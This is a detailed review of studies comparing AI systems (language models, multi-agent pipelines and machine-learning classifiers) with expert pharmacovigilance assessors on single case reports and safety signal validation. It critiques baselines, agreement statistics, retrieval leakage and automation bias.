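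One round of discussion is unlikely to have changed the experts' medical knowledge, so the improvement probably came from shared thresholds and conventions. Chance may also have played a part, because each pilot covered only five case reports. The main study also accepted only reports with full start and end dates for every drug, which removed a common kind of missing data. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, report a kappa of 0.75 on 325 assessments after the same preparation. The two teams share members and sampled reports in the same way, so this result may come from largely the same cases and may not independently confirm the first.

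### Is expert agreement a ceiling for AI?

A developer whose system agrees with experts at a kappa of 0.40 may argue that nobody can expect more, because the experts agree with one another only at 0.40. *Causality of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Yarnold, 2016) applies a similar idea to human assessors, using agreement between independent experts to estimate the upper bound for ratings with the WHO and Naranjo methods.

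A simple example shows where the argument holds. Suppose three experts answer yes or no to a series of drug-event pairs. For each pair there is an answer that experts of this kind tend to give, and each of the three independently departs from it 20% of the time, at random. Two experts then agree when both give the usual answer (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of pairs. An ideal AI would always give the usual answer:

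| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 68% |
| Ideal AI with one expert | 80% |
| Ideal AI with the majority of three experts | 90% |

An expert's inconsistency does limit how well anything can match that expert's answers. In this example, no AI could match one expert on more than 80% of pairs. But that is higher than the 68% agreement between two experts, because only one side is inconsistent when an AI is compared with an expert. If the expert's departures came from a fixed habit, such as a high threshold, an AI trained on that person's past decisions could learn the habit and match the expert even more often.

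A team that compares an AI with a consensus of three experts should not excuse a low score by pointing to low agreement between individual experts. If one expert makes a random slip, the other two outvote it, so the majority answer is more stable than any single expert's, and an AI can match it more often. This gain is smaller if the experts tend to make the same slips, for instance because a confusing narrative misleads all three.

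The argument also fails when a shared convention determines the answers. In the study by Heckmann and colleagues, three master's students and a senior case assessor from the drug company Novo Nordisk followed a written procedure and settled all disagreements together. They scored timing as 0 in 99% of the reports because treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often inferred the timing from context, and its scores matched theirs in only 64% of the reports. This low agreement is weak evidence of how well the model can judge timing. One added instruction might have removed most of the gap, even if clinicians without that convention would disagree widely about the timing.

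Low agreement between experts can also make the benchmark too easy. To agree with the five experts in the study by Arimone and colleagues as well as they agreed with one another, an AI would need a kappa of only 0.05. Random answers would score about 0.

An AI's score is easier to interpret when people have taken the same test. Jung and colleagues trained four pharmacy students in the WHO-UMC criteria and asked each to name the drug most likely to be responsible in every case report. On average, the students named a drug the expert panel had also chosen in 87% of the reports. An AI that scored 87% on the same reports would match trained students, which is a lower standard than matching another expert.

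## AI against experts on single case reports

Agreement between AI and experts on the final causality category of single case reports ranged from 23% to 80% across studies. These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the studies used different reports, rules and reference answers. A useful baseline for each figure is the score of a program that ignores the report and always gives the experts' most common answer.

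### Systems that imitated a centre's experts

The regional pharmacovigilance centre in Porto, Portugal, has used AI for causality assessment since 2018. Its system is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with a probability attached to each link. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review and practical experience* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-year-old man who developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and recovered after stopping it. The network gave an 83% probability that the centre's expert would answer "probable", which is not the same as the probability that the drug caused the hives.

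The researchers report positive predictive values (precision) of 71.4% for "definite" and 87.3% for "probable", and say that every error was one level too low. These statements contradict each other. "Definite" is the highest category, so whenever the network wrongly answers "definite", its answer is too high. The statements would be consistent if the percentages were recall.

The network may also repeat the biases of the expert whose cases shaped it. Nobody has updated it since 2018, so it does not reflect the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, which brought in many more reports from patients.

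*Automatic assessment of adverse drug reaction reports with interactive visual exploration* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prediction model combined with a visual tool for exploring reports. The work was done in China, where experts reviewed only a few of the reports that arrived each year.

### The first language models

A language model can attempt the task without training on a centre's past decisions. Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) were the first to test general-purpose models this way, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the World Health Organization's (WHO) step-by-step method for vaccine reactions to 150 US reports of inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining after COVID-19 vaccination.

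Later papers cite very different results from this study. Heckmann and colleagues give 34% for GPT-3.5-turbo's adherence to the method as a whole. Ha and colleagues give 71% agreement for GPT-3.5-turbo and 53% for Gemini. Lopez and colleagues identify these two figures as the median agreement on individual questions. Neither figure measures agreement on the final category, because a model can match the experts on most questions and still reach a different conclusion.

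Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested whether small models trained on biomedical text would do better. They used ten of the vaccine reports and 140 reports on medicines from FAERS, the FDA's database of case reports. A pharmacist and a senior doctor from Novo Nordisk supplied the reference answers.

Medicine LLaMA-3 8B gave the best result when it used the Naranjo scale and was instructed to reason step by step. It chose the experts' final category in 63.3% of the reports, with an AC1 of 0.644. Its total score matched theirs in only 36 of the 150 reports. Most of the other totals were one or two points off, which often leaves the category unchanged because "possible" covers totals from 1 to 4. "Possible" was also by far the most common category, which tends to raise AC1. Recall across the categories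 was low, so the result is weak evidence that the model could tell the categories apart.

The same model with the same style of instructions reached only 23.3% when it used a WHO method instead of the Naranjo scale. The paper calls this method WHO-UMC but describes a four-step procedure for vaccine reactions, with verdicts such as "indeterminate". Of the 150 reports, 140 were about medicines, so using a vaccine procedure may explain part of the drop.

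The model also tended to give a definite answer when information was missing, while the experts answered "unknown". The two experts reportedly agreed on every question in all 150 reports, and the researchers treat this as the upper limit for AI. Independent experts in other studies have agreed far less. These two probably shared conventions or discussed the cases, so their agreement is a poor guide to how much independent experts would agree.

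### GPT-5.2 and the missing dates

In July 2026, Heckmann and colleagues published a larger test, which used GPT-5.2 on 723 FAERS reports. GPT-5.2 matched the experts' final category in 45.0% of them, compared with 63.3% for the much smaller biomedical model. Yet GPT-5.2 had higher agreement with the experts on every question the researchers compared. For example, its agreement was 63.6% on timing and 74.1% on alternative causes, compared with 54.0% and 52.7% for the smaller model.

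The two studies used different reports and reference answers, which may explain part of this. The effect of GPT-5.2's errors on the total score also matters. Suppose the experts give +2 because they see no alternative cause, +1 for objective evidence and 0 for everything else. The total is 3, or "possible". If GPT-5.2 gives the same +2 and +1 but adds +2 for timing, its total is 5, or "probable". A single difference in convention can therefore change the final category in many reports.

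The three questions that need most judgement gave these results:

| Naranjo question | GPT-5.2 | Always the experts' most common answer | GPT-5.2's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Timing | 63.6% | 99% | 0.011 |
| 5. Alternative causes | 74.1% | At least 78% | 0.180 |
| 10. Objective evidence | 65.4% | About 91% | 0.220 |

The third-column figures for questions 5 and 10 follow from the published entropy of the experts' answers, a measure of how much the answers varied. On all three questions, a program that never read a report would have agreed with the experts more often than GPT-5.2 did. The model's total scores also had a correlation of only 0.08 with the experts' totals, so they gave almost no indication of which reports the experts would score higher.

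When dates were missing, the experts scored timing as 0, while GPT-5.2 inferred it from context. It is not clear that the experts' convention was better. The researchers set a high threshold for timing in the table of acceptable agreement they drew up with GSK, on the grounds that an event that came before the drug would not have led to a case report. By that argument, the answer should nearly always be "yes", which supports the model's reasoning. A team may still prefer the experts' rule because it is stricter about evidence.

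For objective evidence, the instructions did contain the rule. If the event was a medical sign, meaning something a doctor can observe or measure, GPT-5.2 was supposed to assume that somebody had done the appropriate tests. The model still often withheld the point, because it tended not to assume a test that the report did not mention. That would often be good practice for an assessor, but it was an error under this rule.

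### How agreement rose from 45% to 72%

Heckmann and colleagues then tried to improve the result by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 2, the maximum for GPT-5.2, its choices vary most. On a subset of 100 reports, agreement on the final category rose from 45.0% at temperature 0 to 72.0% when a search procedure chose the temperature for each case.

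Temperature had no general effect. When the researchers ran 100 reports at ten temperatures each, the average agreement score stayed between 0.648 and 0.695, with no trend. A test of question 5 on all 723 reports found no clear effect either. The researchers' explanation is that each report has its own best temperature.

The search looked for temperatures that gave a high value on this metric:

Metric = sum over the questions of *H* × (similarity − penalty)

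*H* is the entropy of the experts' answers to the question, so questions that the experts always answered the same way add nothing to the metric. Similarity measures how close the model's written reasoning is to the expert's. The penalty is 0 if the model gives the expert's score and 1 otherwise. Calculating the metric therefore requires the expert's score and reasoning for the same report that the model is assessing. The metric averaged 0.588 for reports that ended up in the right category and −0.068 for the others, so choosing a high value was nearly the same as choosing the right answer.

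The published counts give one temperature per report: 45 below 0.1, five between 0.1 and 1, and 50 above 1. The metric was about equally high at both ends of the range, which suggests that agreement near 0 was also around 70%. But the original run, at exactly 0, reached only 45%. Temperature cannot explain this gap, because the two settings were practically the same. Either the search tried several runs for each report and kept the one closest to the expert's answer, or something other than temperature changed.

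If the search kept the best run, it could easily produce a large gain. Suppose a model matches the experts in 45% of reports on any one try, and its tries are independent. The chance that at least one of two tries matches is 1 − 0.55², or 70%. With three tries, it is 83%. Real tries on the same report are not independent, so the same gain would take more tries, but it would still come from knowing the experts' answers.

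A team assessing a new report, such as the one about the man on velorine, could not calculate the metric until an expert had answered all the questions, and by then the team would no longer need the model. The 72.0% shows that GPT-5.2 can produce the experts' category for many reports, but it does not show that a user could tell which of the model's answers to keep. To show a gain for new cases, the researchers would need a rule that picks the temperature from features of the report, and would have to test that rule on reports they had not used to find it. They name the search for such features as a next step.

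The 72.0% is also less impressive than it looks beside the starting point. The published percentages imply that the experts rated 65 of the 100 reports "possible" and 35 "doubtful", so answering "possible" every time would have scored 65%. Two other versions of the search, which used a different metric, reached 64.0% and 61.0%.

### MARCA's four agents

Lopez and colleagues took another approach in October 2026. Their system, MARCA, divides the work among four agents, each of which uses a language model for one task:

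1. The first, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, searches the medical literature for the drug and the event and summarises up to three articles.
2. The second, using DeepSeek-V3.2, checks whether the event is on the drug's US label.
3. The third, also using DeepSeek-V3.2, classifies the event as a sign or a symptom, as a stand-in for question 10.
4. The fourth, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, combines the case details with the literature summary and writes a causality report.

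The fourth agent's report rates the link as high, medium or low but gives no Naranjo scores. A junior assessor turned the agents' written output into scores. The resulting categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FAERS reports, compared with 55.5% for always answering "doubtful". Several features of the design make it hard to say how much of this agreement is due to the AI.

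The junior assessor who scored the agents' texts had also made the first assessment of all 1,562 pairs for the reference. A senior expert then reviewed these assessments, and the two settled any differences. The study's written procedure kept the AI's output hidden until the reference was final, so the output could not influence the reference. But when scoring the agents' texts, the assessor already knew the cases and had helped decide the final answers, and could easily have read an ambiguous text in line with the earlier decision. The 79.4% therefore partly reflects the assessor agreeing with their own earlier decisions, which probably raises the figure. To measure by how much, another person who has not seen the reference would need to score the same texts.

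The kappa of 0.922 on question 10 shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 and the experts classify events as signs or symptoms in much the same way. It does not show that the model can find and weigh evidence in a case report, because the third agent saw only the name of the event. The agent would classify pancreatitis as a sign whether or not the report mentioned a blood test. The experts seem to have judged by the name as well. Such reports seldom contain test results, and under the study's written procedure an event term alone does not establish objective confirmation, yet the experts gave the point in 72% of pairs.

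This also affects the final category. The experts found an alternative cause, which scores −1, in about 83% of pairs, and most of the remaining questions scored 0. In such a pair, the total can rise above 0 only if the event is on the label and is also a sign. For most of the test set, the choice between "doubtful" and "possible" therefore depended on checking the label and classifying the event term.

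**The retrieval store contained other test cases.** MARCA can look up similar cases that experts have already assessed and add the experts' scores and reasons to its instructions. These cases came from the same 1,562 pairs used in the test, and the researchers removed only the report under assessment from the store. For question 10, the system searched for similar event terms, so a pair with pancreatitis could retrieve the experts' score for pancreatitis in another report. This setup tests whether the system can apply the same experts' habits consistently. A company with its own archive of assessed cases might want that, but the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform with other experts or without such an archive.

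The overlap probably affected the main result too. Without retrieval, the AI scored lower than the experts on question 10 for 49 of the 60 pairs in a subset. The main results cover all 1,562 pairs but include only 42 such cases. At least some of the main scores must therefore have been made with retrieval.

**The retrieval comparison used only pairs with earlier disagreements.** The researchers chose 60 pairs on which the system without retrieval had disagreed with the experts on at least one of questions 2, 5 and 10. On these pairs, retrieval appeared to raise agreement from 18.3% to 100% for objective evidence and from 65.0% to 83.3% for alternative causes, but this selection can produce a gain even if retrieval does not help. If two equally good systems each get 900 of 1,000 pairs right and make their errors independently, the second will score about 90% on the 100 pairs where the first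 scores 0%. The selection also leaves out pairs that the system got right without retrieval but wrong with it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge the selection, and add that they could not trace the scores labelled as using retrieval to the original runs. A fair comparison would use a random sample of pairs and a retrieval store built from other reports.

### Two opposite references for alternative causes

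MARCA did worst on question 5, whether the reaction had an alternative cause, with 85.4% agreement. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 83%. The published means and counts imply that the experts ruled out alternative causes in about 260 pairs, and that the AI-assisted scores did so in only about 55 of these. This difference probably explains most of the 195 pairs that moved from "possible" to "doubtful".

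The reference answers differ sharply between the two studies. Experts saw no alternative cause in at least 78% of reports in the GPT-5.2 study, but saw one in about 83% of pairs in the MARCA study. Both teams worked at the University of Copenhagen and drew their cases from the same FAERS extract. A single report supplied 371 of MARCA's pairs, but it cannot explain the difference, because the share of pairs with an alternative cause would still be at least 78% without it.

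The written rules differ for reports that mention no other cause. In the GPT-5.2 study's procedure, the example answer for such a case is +2. Under MARCA's procedure, a lack of reported illnesses or other medicines is not enough for +2. The choice of reports, among other things, may also contribute to the contrast. But a model that suited one reference could do badly on the other with the same medical knowledge, so comparing a model's percentage on this question across studies is close to meaningless.

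### Reports with complete dates

Ha and colleagues avoided the problem of missing dates by accepting only reports with full start and end dates for every drug. The 55 reports yielded 337 drug-event pairs. Three experts judged each pair independently and a majority vote settled differences, which gave the study a stronger reference than the others had. The researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) with six styles of instruction each, using the WHO-UMC categories.

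Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, reaching a kappa of 0.641 when instructed to reason step by step. Combining several such answers gave a kappa of 0.640 and an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 60.8% for a program that always answered "unlikely". The best result for GPT-5.4 was a kappa of 0.495 and an accuracy of 68.6%. These are the best results from 24 combinations of model and instructions on the same reports, so they are probably somewhat too high. The confidence intervals for different instructions overlapped considerably.

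The overall figures hide a large difference between categories:

| Experts' answer | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92% |
| Probable | 87 | 79% |
| Possible | 39 | 28% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 91% |

The percentages cover five runs per pair. The figure for "certain" comes from only five pairs, which the researchers added because the original sample contained none. Many of the "unlikely" pairs may have been easy to judge, since the reports listed several drugs and most of them probably didn't cause the reaction.

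"Possible" is the category for cases with competing explanations or incomplete information. Of the pairs that experts rated "possible", the model moved 41% to "unlikely" and 32% to "probable". Ha and colleagues suggest using models for a first sorting and having experts carefully review whatever the model calls "possible". That review would miss most of the pairs that experts consider "possible", because the model put 72% of them in another category. A team that wants experts to see the borderline cases needs another way to find them, such as flagging reports with several plausible causes.

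Repeating a run did not always give the same answer, even at temperature 0. Fleiss' kappa among five runs of the same model ranged from 0.730 to 0.915, depending on the model and instructions. The kappa among the three experts was 0.762. The two measure different things, because a model can make the same mistake in every run, while experts who work separately have at least some chance of correcting one another.

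### Which questions models answer as experts do

The three studies that used the Naranjo scale reported these levels of agreement, with kappa in brackets where available:

| Naranjo question | Medicine LLaMA-3 8B | GPT-5.2 | MARCA (Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Timing | 54.0% | 63.6% (0.011) | 96.8% (0.491) |
| 3. Recovery after stopping | 80.0% | 87.1% (0.098) | 100% (1.000) |
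| 5. Alternative causes | 52.7% | 74.1% (0.180) | 85.4% (0.269) |
| 10. Objective evidence | 63.3% | 65.4% (0.220) | 96.8% (0.922) |

Models come closest to experts when they can look up the answer. On question 1, about earlier reports of the reaction, MARCA could consult the label and agreed with the experts on 89.3% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.787. The biomedical models had no access to labels and did poorly. On recovery after stopping the drug, MARCA's scores matched the experts' on every pair, including the 16 where the patient had recovered. FAERS has a coded field for this, so a model mostly has to read it, although GPT-5.2 still differed from the experts in 13% of reports. Models also do well at classifying an event as a sign or symptom, but this is a different task from checking the evidence.

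The results on timing depend on the rule for missing dates. MARCA's retrieval instructions specified a score of 0 when the treatment and event dates were both missing, which was also the experts' usual answer. GPT-5.2 had no such rule, so the increase from 63.6% to 96.8% is poor evidence that four agents assess timing better than one model.

On question 5, none of these models agreed with the experts much more often than a fixed answer would. This question requires the most medical judgement, and experts often disagree on it. The weak results for "possible" in the study by Ha and colleagues are consistent with this, since that category often means that another cause could explain the event.

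Questions 4 and 6 to 9, such as those on restarting the drug or measuring toxic drug levels, remain largely untested because FAERS reports almost never contain this information. Clinical trial reports would be a better test because they record far more of it.

None of these results come from the newest models. The most recent model tested was a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. Lopez and colleagues used GPT-6 in October to help prepare their figures, but the system they evaluated ran on older models. Newer models may well be better at spotting alternative causes. They still cannot determine a treatment date that nobody reported, so their agreement with experts on timing will still depend on whether they are instructed to infer it or to answer "do not know".

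## Models against experts on safety signals

A reviewer deciding whether velorine with pancreatitis deserves full assessment has to consider all twelve reports, the label, the literature and any earlier conclusions colleagues reached about the pair. Comparing AI with experts is harder for these decisions than for single case reports, because each expert decision takes longer and the most important answer, "this is a signal", is rare.

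### The Bayer experiment

*Supervised Machine Learning-Based Decision Support for Signal Validation Classification* (Imran, Bhatti and colleagues, 2022) tested, at the drug company Bayer, whether a model could predict how safety experts would classify alerts. Every month, Bayer's software looked for drug-event pairs with at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. If experts had already reviewed a pair, the software raised a new alert only when the pair's share of the drug's reports had also grown by at least half since the last review.

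A safety expert then put each alert in one of six categories, shown here with hypothetical reasons for velorine:

| Category | Possible reason for velorine with pancreatitis |
|---|---|
| Signal | The reports suggest a new risk that needs further assessment |
| Listed or expected reaction | The label already mentions pancreatitis |
| Confounding by indication | High triglycerides, the reason for treatment, explain the cases |
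| No adverse reaction | The reports do not describe a reaction to the drug |
| Recently investigated | Colleagues assessed the pair a few months ago |
| Medical judgement | The expert has some other medical reason to close the pair |

Only the first category sends the pair forward. The other five close it and record why.

Bayer's model used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts alerts through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than half of the reports are serious. The training program builds one small tree, finds where its predictions are wrong, and adds another tree to reduce those errors. The program ran 100 such rounds for Bayer's model, and no tree was more than three questions deep.

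The model's inputs were mostly totals and percentages across all the reports for a pair. If two of five reports recorded that the reaction returned when the patient restarted the drug, the model received "2" and "40%". It also received a count of how often experts had previously put the same pair in each category, but not the report narratives.

The retrospective phase used 2,105 past decisions on three products, dating from August 2014 to September 2020. The researchers trained models on 70% of the decisions and tested them on the rest, treating pairs with and without an earlier decision separately. Accuracy was 84% for pairs with an earlier decision and 83% for pairs without one. Always predicting "medical judgement" would have given accuracies of 62% and 64%, respectively.

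These results may be somewhat too high. The researchers drew the test alerts at random from all six years, so a model could learn from a decision made in 2019 and predict one made in 2016. The case data also ran to August 2020, and the researchers mention no earlier cut-off for older alerts, so the model may have used reports that arrived after the expert had decided.

From February to April 2021, the researchers ran a single model alongside the live work on six products. Each month, the experts received its predictions, made their own decisions and said whether the predictions had helped. The researchers then added these decisions to the training data. The model's answer matched the expert's exactly for 112 of 133 alerts, or 84.2%. The monthly rates were 86.0%, 83.3% and 83.3%.

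| Alerts in the live phase | Number | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| First alert for the pair | 43 | 72.1% |
| Recurring alert | 90 | 90.0% |
| Medical judgement | 94 | 92.6% |
| No adverse reaction | 14 | 78.6% |
| Listed or expected reaction | 13 | 38.5% |
| Confounding by indication | 11 | 81.8% |
| Recently investigated | 1 | 0% |
| Signal | 0 | Not measurable |

It is unclear whether these categories are the experts' or the model's. According to the paper's text, the experts put no alert under "recently investigated", but the published table has one there, so the rows may show the model's answers. If they do, 92.6% would be the model's precision for "medical judgement", not its recall.

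### What the match rate measured

If the rows show the experts' answers, a program that always chose "medical judgement" would have matched 94 of the 133 live decisions, or 71%. If they show the model's answers, that program would have matched between 65% and 76%. The model's 84.2% is better, but by much less than it seems without this comparison. If the model used each category about as often as the experts did, kappa would be about 0.67.

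On first alerts, the model matched the experts 72.1% of the time, about as often as the constant answer does across all alerts. The paper doesn't give the mix of categories for first alerts, so the constant answer might do better or worse on them. There were only 43 first alerts, so the 95% interval for the model's agreement rate is wide, from 57% to 83%.

The experts classified none of the 133 alerts as a signal, so a program that closed every pair would have agreed with them every time on whether a pair should go forward. The retrospective test data contained one signal, and the model missed it. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can predict the reason for closing a pair, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model would recognise a pair that should stay open.

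An exact match is also a poor guide to the harm an error could do. If the model answers "confounding by indication" and the expert answers "medical judgement", the comparison counts an error, even though the pair is closed either way. The "medical judgement" category also covers several kinds of reason, so two such answers count as a match even if one was chosen because the reports are poor and the other because the timing is implausible.

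The researchers knew that signals were too rare in their data. They tried SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare categories, but it slightly lowered accuracy. They planned to train one model to separate signals from non-signals, using more products and outside data, and a second to predict the reason for closing. This would at least let a team report recall for signals separately.

The match rate for "listed or expected reaction" was only 38.5%. Prediction may be the wrong method here, because somebody can look up whether a label mentions, for example, pancreatitis. Software that compares the event with the label could do most of this work.

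### Past decisions as inputs

For recurring alerts, the counts of earlier decisions were the model's most influential inputs. If experts had closed a drug-event pair as "listed" twice before, the model tended to predict "listed". This is reasonable for a tool meant to make decisions consistent. Experts also usually repeated decisions of "listed" and "confounding by indication" when a pair came back.

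However, the comparison is partly circular as a test of judgement. When the model matches the expert on a recurring alert, it may have assessed the evidence as an expert would, or it may only have predicted that the expert would repeat an earlier decision. It would help to know how often a program that always repeated the last decision on the pair would match the experts, but Imran and colleagues do not report this. If that figure were also about 90%, the case data would have added little for recurring alerts.

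Relying on past decisions is riskiest when the evidence has changed, and a recurring alert always means that reporting has increased. Suppose an expert closed the signal for velorine and pancreatitis in 2019 because high triglycerides could explain the three reports. By 2021 there are twelve reports, including one of a patient who fell ill again after restarting the drug. That case is a reason to reconsider the 2019 decision, but the decision still pushes the model's prediction towards "confounding by indication".

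The model also relied on human judgement when a pair had no earlier decision. Its most influential input for these pairs was the percentage of reports in which the company had judged the event unrelated to the drug, so company staff had already assessed much of the evidence before the model classified the pair.

### Predictions the experts saw first

Before deciding, experts in the live phase saw the model's prediction, its confidence score, the three inputs that most affected the prediction, and the probabilities of the other categories. The match rate may therefore partly reflect the model's influence on the experts, known as automation bias.

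The experts said they thought more carefully when the model disagreed with them, and the researchers concluded that the predictions "stimulated rather than biased" the process. But people may not notice when a suggestion has influenced them, so the experts' own account is weak evidence that the predictions didn't bias them.

The retrospective results offer a rough check, because those experts had decided before the model existed:

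| | Retrospective phase | Live phase |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without an earlier decision | 83% | 72.1% |
| Pairs with an earlier decision | 84% | 90.0% |

Agreement rose only for recurring alerts. It should have risen in both groups if the experts had simply followed the predictions, which suggests that the predictions did not have an overwhelming influence on them. But the two phases covered different products, and the retrospective figures may be too high, so the comparison could easily miss a smaller effect. The overall rate stayed near 84% partly because 68% of the live alerts were recurring, compared with 26% in the retrospective phase. If the live phase had had the same share of recurring alerts as the retrospective phase, its rate would have been about 77%.

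Bayer could have measured how much the predictions influenced the experts by hiding the prediction for a random half of the alerts until the expert had decided. With about 66 alerts in each half, the difference in match rates would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so three months of work would have revealed only a large effect.

Decisions from February and March also went into the training data for the next month, so later versions of the model learned from any influence its predictions had on the experts. A team that wants to keep retraining a model can avoid this by recording which decisions experts made without seeing a prediction.

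The experts also had information that the model lacked, such as how the drug works in the body and how common the event is in the population. The study did not compare two experts on the same alerts, so it is unclear whether 84% is close to how often experts agree with each other.

### A fixed rule against seven clinicians

*Comparison of a pharmacovigilance screening heuristic with expert clinical consensus* (Umer, Afzal and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study from Karachi, measured agreement among the experts. The researchers used records from 2018 to 2022 to calculate how strongly each drug was associated with a coded adverse reaction. A rule sorted 82 of these associations into four categories, and seven clinicians independently did the same. Their most frequent answer counted as the consensus.

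The rule is not a learned model. The researchers chose its thresholds themselves, and it learned nothing from past expert decisions. It used the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a reaction with and without the drug, along with the reaction rate, the number of prescriptions and a significance test:

| Category | Main thresholds of the rule | Rule | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True signal | Odds ratio above 1.5, reaction rate above 5%, at least 200 prescriptions | 26 | 55 |
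| Likely confounding | Odds ratio 1.0 to 1.5, at least 200 prescriptions | 22 | 11 |
| Reverse causation | Odds ratio above 2.0, reaction rate above 25%, under 2,000 prescriptions | 16 | 2 |
| No signal | Everything else | 18 | 14 |

"Reverse causation" here means that the patients' illness, or the reason for giving the drug, explains the high reaction rate.

The rule and the consensus agreed on 30 of the 82 associations, or 36.6%, with a kappa of 0.106. A program that always answered "true signal" would have agreed on 67%. In 36 of the 52 disagreements, the clinicians chose "true signal" and the rule did not.

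The clinicians appear to have relied heavily on what they already knew about each drug. They called the tuberculosis drug isoniazid a true signal, whereas the rule classified its odds ratio of 6.30 as reverse causation. They also called the anticoagulant enoxaparin a true signal, although its odds ratio of 0.94 showed no excess of reactions. The rule classified epinephrine as a true signal and the clinicians called it no signal, but both were probably wrong. Doctors give epinephrine to treat severe reactions, so Umer and colleagues consider reverse causation the best answer.

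Parts of the design made agreement less likely. The clinicians received the drug's name, the odds ratio with its confidence interval and p-value, and the number of prescriptions, but not the reaction rate that the rule used. The published list of this information does not name a reaction either. A clinician asked about isoniazid without a specific reaction could reasonably answer "true signal", because the drug has several well-known toxic effects.

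The rule's categories also overlap. A drug with 500 prescriptions, an odds ratio of 6 and a reaction rate of 30% meets the thresholds for both "true signal" and "reverse causation", and the published rule includes no order of priority. Giving "true signal" priority could have changed as many as eleven disagreements into agreements, for an agreement rate of up to 50%.

The biggest problem is the reference, which is the majority judgement of seven clinicians. Fleiss' kappa among them was approximately 0, so they agreed no more often than expected by chance. Their majority can still look decisive. If each clinician called a random 58% of the associations true signals, whatever the drug, the majority would choose "true signal" for about 67% of the associations, the same share as in the study.

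The low agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule is good or bad. Umer and colleagues suggest that the rule could sort associations first and pass the ambiguous ones to experts, but they say this approach needs a prospective test. Such a test would first need a reference on which clinicians agree better than chance. Naming the reaction, giving clinicians all the data and discussing practice cases with them might achieve that.

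### Dismissing alerts automatically

Some systems try to reduce the number of alerts before experts see them. Al-Azzawi, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Signal Detection*, tried this with galcanezumab, a medicine that prevents migraine. They compared its reports in the FDA's database with those of four other migraine medicines, which produced 399 alerts. For each alert, the method worked as follows:

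1. A decision tree looked for other drugs that patients with the event took more often in one group of reports than in the other.
2. The researchers checked whether the labels of those drugs listed the event.
3. If so, they removed the reports that named these drugs and repeated the disproportionality analysis.
4. If the result no longer passed the threshold, they dismissed the alert.

The method dismissed 59 alerts (15%) and left 340 for people to review. None of the dismissals came from the comparison with fremanezumab, the medicine whose reports most resembled those of galcanezumab. The method did not automate the second step's label check, which takes much of the time in ordinary validation.

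The researchers did not ask experts whether they would have dismissed the same 59 alerts. They did test the decision tree on simulated data, where it found the drug they had planted as an alternative cause in all three scenarios. This supports the first step but does not show whether the dismissals were right.

When a patient also took another drug that lists the event on its label, that drug is only a possible cause. Suppose velorine had just 200 reports, four of them of pancreatitis, against the same background of 0.5%. The ratio would be 4, and the lower end of its interval would be 1.5, enough for an alert. If two of the four patients also took a drug known to cause pancreatitis, removing their reports would lower that end to about 0.5 and the alert would disappear, even though velorine may have caused all four cases.

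Checking such a system against experts would take fairly little time. One assessor could review the 59 dismissed alerts in about 20 hours, at 20 minutes each. The review could also include some of the remaining alerts, so that the assessor could not tell which ones the system had dismissed. Even if the assessor agreed with every dismissal, up to about 5% of similar dismissals could still be wrong by that assessor's standard.

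### Rankings and expert choices

Other systems rank drug-event pairs and leave the decision to people. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's predictive model in live use. In May 2014, the centre scored pairs of new drugs and critical events that had at most 30 reports from at least two countries. Reviewers started with the highest scores and selected some pairs for in-depth expert assessment. Because this design reviews only flagged pairs, it can measure how useful the high scores are but not recall.

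Experts may also have good reasons not to choose the highest-ranked outcomes on a list. Dijkstra, Schink and colleagues (2024), in *A discovery and verification approach to pharmacovigilance using electronic healthcare data*, ranked 3,795 diagnosis codes by how strongly German insurance records linked them to the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. They ranked the codes with each of four methods, including a machine-learning method called a random forest, and added up the ranks. A committee of pharmacologists, physicians, statisticians and pharmacoepidemiologists then chose outcomes for further study.

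The committee chose acute liver injury, acute cystitis, epilepsy and seizures, and sepsis, along with two kinds of bleeding that served as known reactions for comparison. None of the first four was among the ten highest-ranked codes, which included bleeding in the gut and anaemia from blood loss. The committee wanted serious, unknown reactions, while the ranking measured only the strength of the association. Counting how many top-ranked codes the committee chose would therefore have made the methods look useless. A fairer comparison would first remove known reactions from the ranking.

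The methods also gave different results. Three ranked acute cystitis among the strongest 2% of codes, while the fourth ranked it outside the top 10%. A team that compared experts with only one method could have reached a different conclusion about how well algorithms and experts agree.

### Experts and AI against later label changes

When an expert closes a drug-event pair and an AI flags it, a later label change can help show who was right, although it is an imperfect standard of truth. An agreement figure only measures how often the two gave the same answer. The team can score the expert's original decision and the AI's answer against the same outcome, and look for situations in which one does better.

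*Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration*, a project with a large European drug company, compares the company's past expert decisions and an AI model that uses language models against FDA label changes. The researchers want to know how the performance of each varies with disease area and data quality, and whether the experts have consistent biases. They also plan field experiments on how experts use the AI's recommendations. The project page describes the work as in progress and gives no results.

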